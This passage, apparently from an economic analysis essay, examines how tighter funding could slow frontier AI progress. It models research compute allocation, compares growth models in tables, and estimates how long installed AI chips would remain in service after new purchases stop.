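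Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, but the company's accounts also show research spending growing quickly. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion in compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. That is at least $4.5 billion in six months, compared with a reported $4.1 billion in all of 2025. However, Anthropic's compute spending was already growing fourfold a year, so this doesn't show that research compute began growing faster.

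### A model with a much shorter delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Gan also assumes that AI contributes more to research as it improves, with AI systems at the end of the period making research ten times as productive as those at the start.

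At full speed, the period takes 18 months, with total compute growing fourfold a year and half of it going to research. Cutting the research share to a quarter extends the period by only about four months, to 22.1 months, because the lab reaches each stage later, when it has more compute.

That result depends on compute continuing to grow, which a funding squeeze could prevent. The table compares Gan's formula, applied to slower growth, with the model of Whitfill and colleagues. For no growth, it uses β = 1, a round number that fits their other estimates.

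| Growth in compute per year | Gan's model | Whitfill and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 18 months | 18 months |
| Twofold | 22.5 months | 36 months |
| None | 32 months | About 40 years |

The models differ so much because in one, research gets easier as AI improves, while in the other, it gets harder as researchers use up good ideas. Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model to data mostly from before AI did much of the research. Gan assumed parameter values to study a race between labs and did not estimate them. METR's findings suggest something between the two for now, since AI is clearly speeding up research but labs are still buying far more compute.

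### What would a lab cut first?

Labs already have to divide scarce compute between customers and research. *Anthropic is Winning*, a podcast summary, says Anthropic holds daily meetings to do this.

A lab short of money could move compute from research to paying customers. Downing reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so the lab has a lot of compute it could move. Suppose research took 60% of the roughly $10 billion third-quarter bill. Halving research spending would have saved $3 billion and turned an operating loss of $0.6 billion into a profit of $2.4 billion. The profit would have been larger if there were enough demand to sell that compute to customers instead.

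A lab that did this might survive for years, but its models would improve more slowly. The starvation argument is a prediction of that slowdown, so it can be right even if the lab never goes bankrupt.

This choice works less well if slow adoption caused the squeeze, because few new customers would buy the compute. The lab would have to rent less compute instead, but its contracts could prevent that for a year or more. Until the contracts allowed it, a lab that could still pay its bills might as well use the spare chips for research.

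The alternative is to protect research and ration customers' compute. Anthropic had to limit usage in spring 2026 when demand outgrew its servers, and Axios reported that paying customers were running into those limits and outages. Anthropic kept growing, but rationing is expensive for a lab that depends on sales. At a 70% gross margin, each dollar of compute withheld from customers costs the lab about $3.30 in revenue. The lab would also learn less from how people use its models.

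Google DeepMind and Meta's lab can best afford to ration customers' usage, because their parents' advertising profits could pay for research. Alphabet could also give Google DeepMind any chips that cloud customers such as Anthropic no longer used, and Meta has little outside AI revenue to lose. The rocket and satellite businesses of SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, are much smaller than Alphabet's and Meta's advertising businesses, but SpaceX could take back data centres it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic stopped paying.

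Anthropic would have to rely on its cash. If research costs started at $24 billion a year and doubled annually, the cash would cover them for about three years without any revenue, provided Anthropic didn't need it for other expenses. OpenAI would have to cut research spending much sooner.

Competition gives every lab a reason to protect research. In Gan's model, labs devote so much compute to research mainly because they are racing for commercial leadership, and when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. If tighter funding forced OpenAI to cut research, another lab might therefore take the lead without frontier progress slowing much. Alphabet, the richest lab, would keep advancing unless its funding tightened too.

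Outsiders may eventually be able to see which choice a lab makes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute.

### After the spending stops

Compute would probably keep growing for a year or two after new orders stopped, because of contracts already signed. Chips already in service would last longer than that. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so most installed capacity is very new. If that continued until a sudden halt, about 60% of capacity would be less than a year old and 84% less than two years old.

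The next table shows how much capacity would remain if nobody installed another chip. It assumes that every chip stops working at the same age, so a real decline would be smoother.

| Years after the last installation | Capacity left if chips last four years | Capacity left if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 99% |
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% |
| 4 | None | 84% |
| 5 | None | 60% |

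Six years may be more accurate during a halt, because owners would have less reason to retire working chips if nobody were buying new ones.

Labs that still had money could also rent more of the existing chips. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so one lab could grow several times larger without anyone making another chip. If bankruptcies halved rental prices, the same budget would buy twice the compute, equal to six months of growth at fourfold a year. A 90% fall would buy ten times the compute, equal to about 20 months of growth at that rate.

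Each price fall gives a lab that boost only once, and prices might not stay low for long. If half the world's AI chips stood idle and use then doubled every year, the glut would disappear within a year. It could last two or three years if use grew slowly, which is more likely if weak adoption caused the bust. By then the oldest chips would be wearing out.

If funding tightened, researchers would keep finding better methods, but more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues' results imply that methods have been improving about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval about 2 to 37). With β equal to 1 and experimental compute held flat, methods would improve 2.3-fold in the first year. After three years the total gain would be 4.8-fold, compared with about 44-fold at the old pace, and methods would be improving by only about 30% a year.

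Using AI systems as researchers could raise those figures, since existing models could keep proposing and testing ideas on chips that are already installed. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic was adding compute rapidly at the time. Nobody has yet observed how much AI can speed up research in a lab whose compute has stopped growing.
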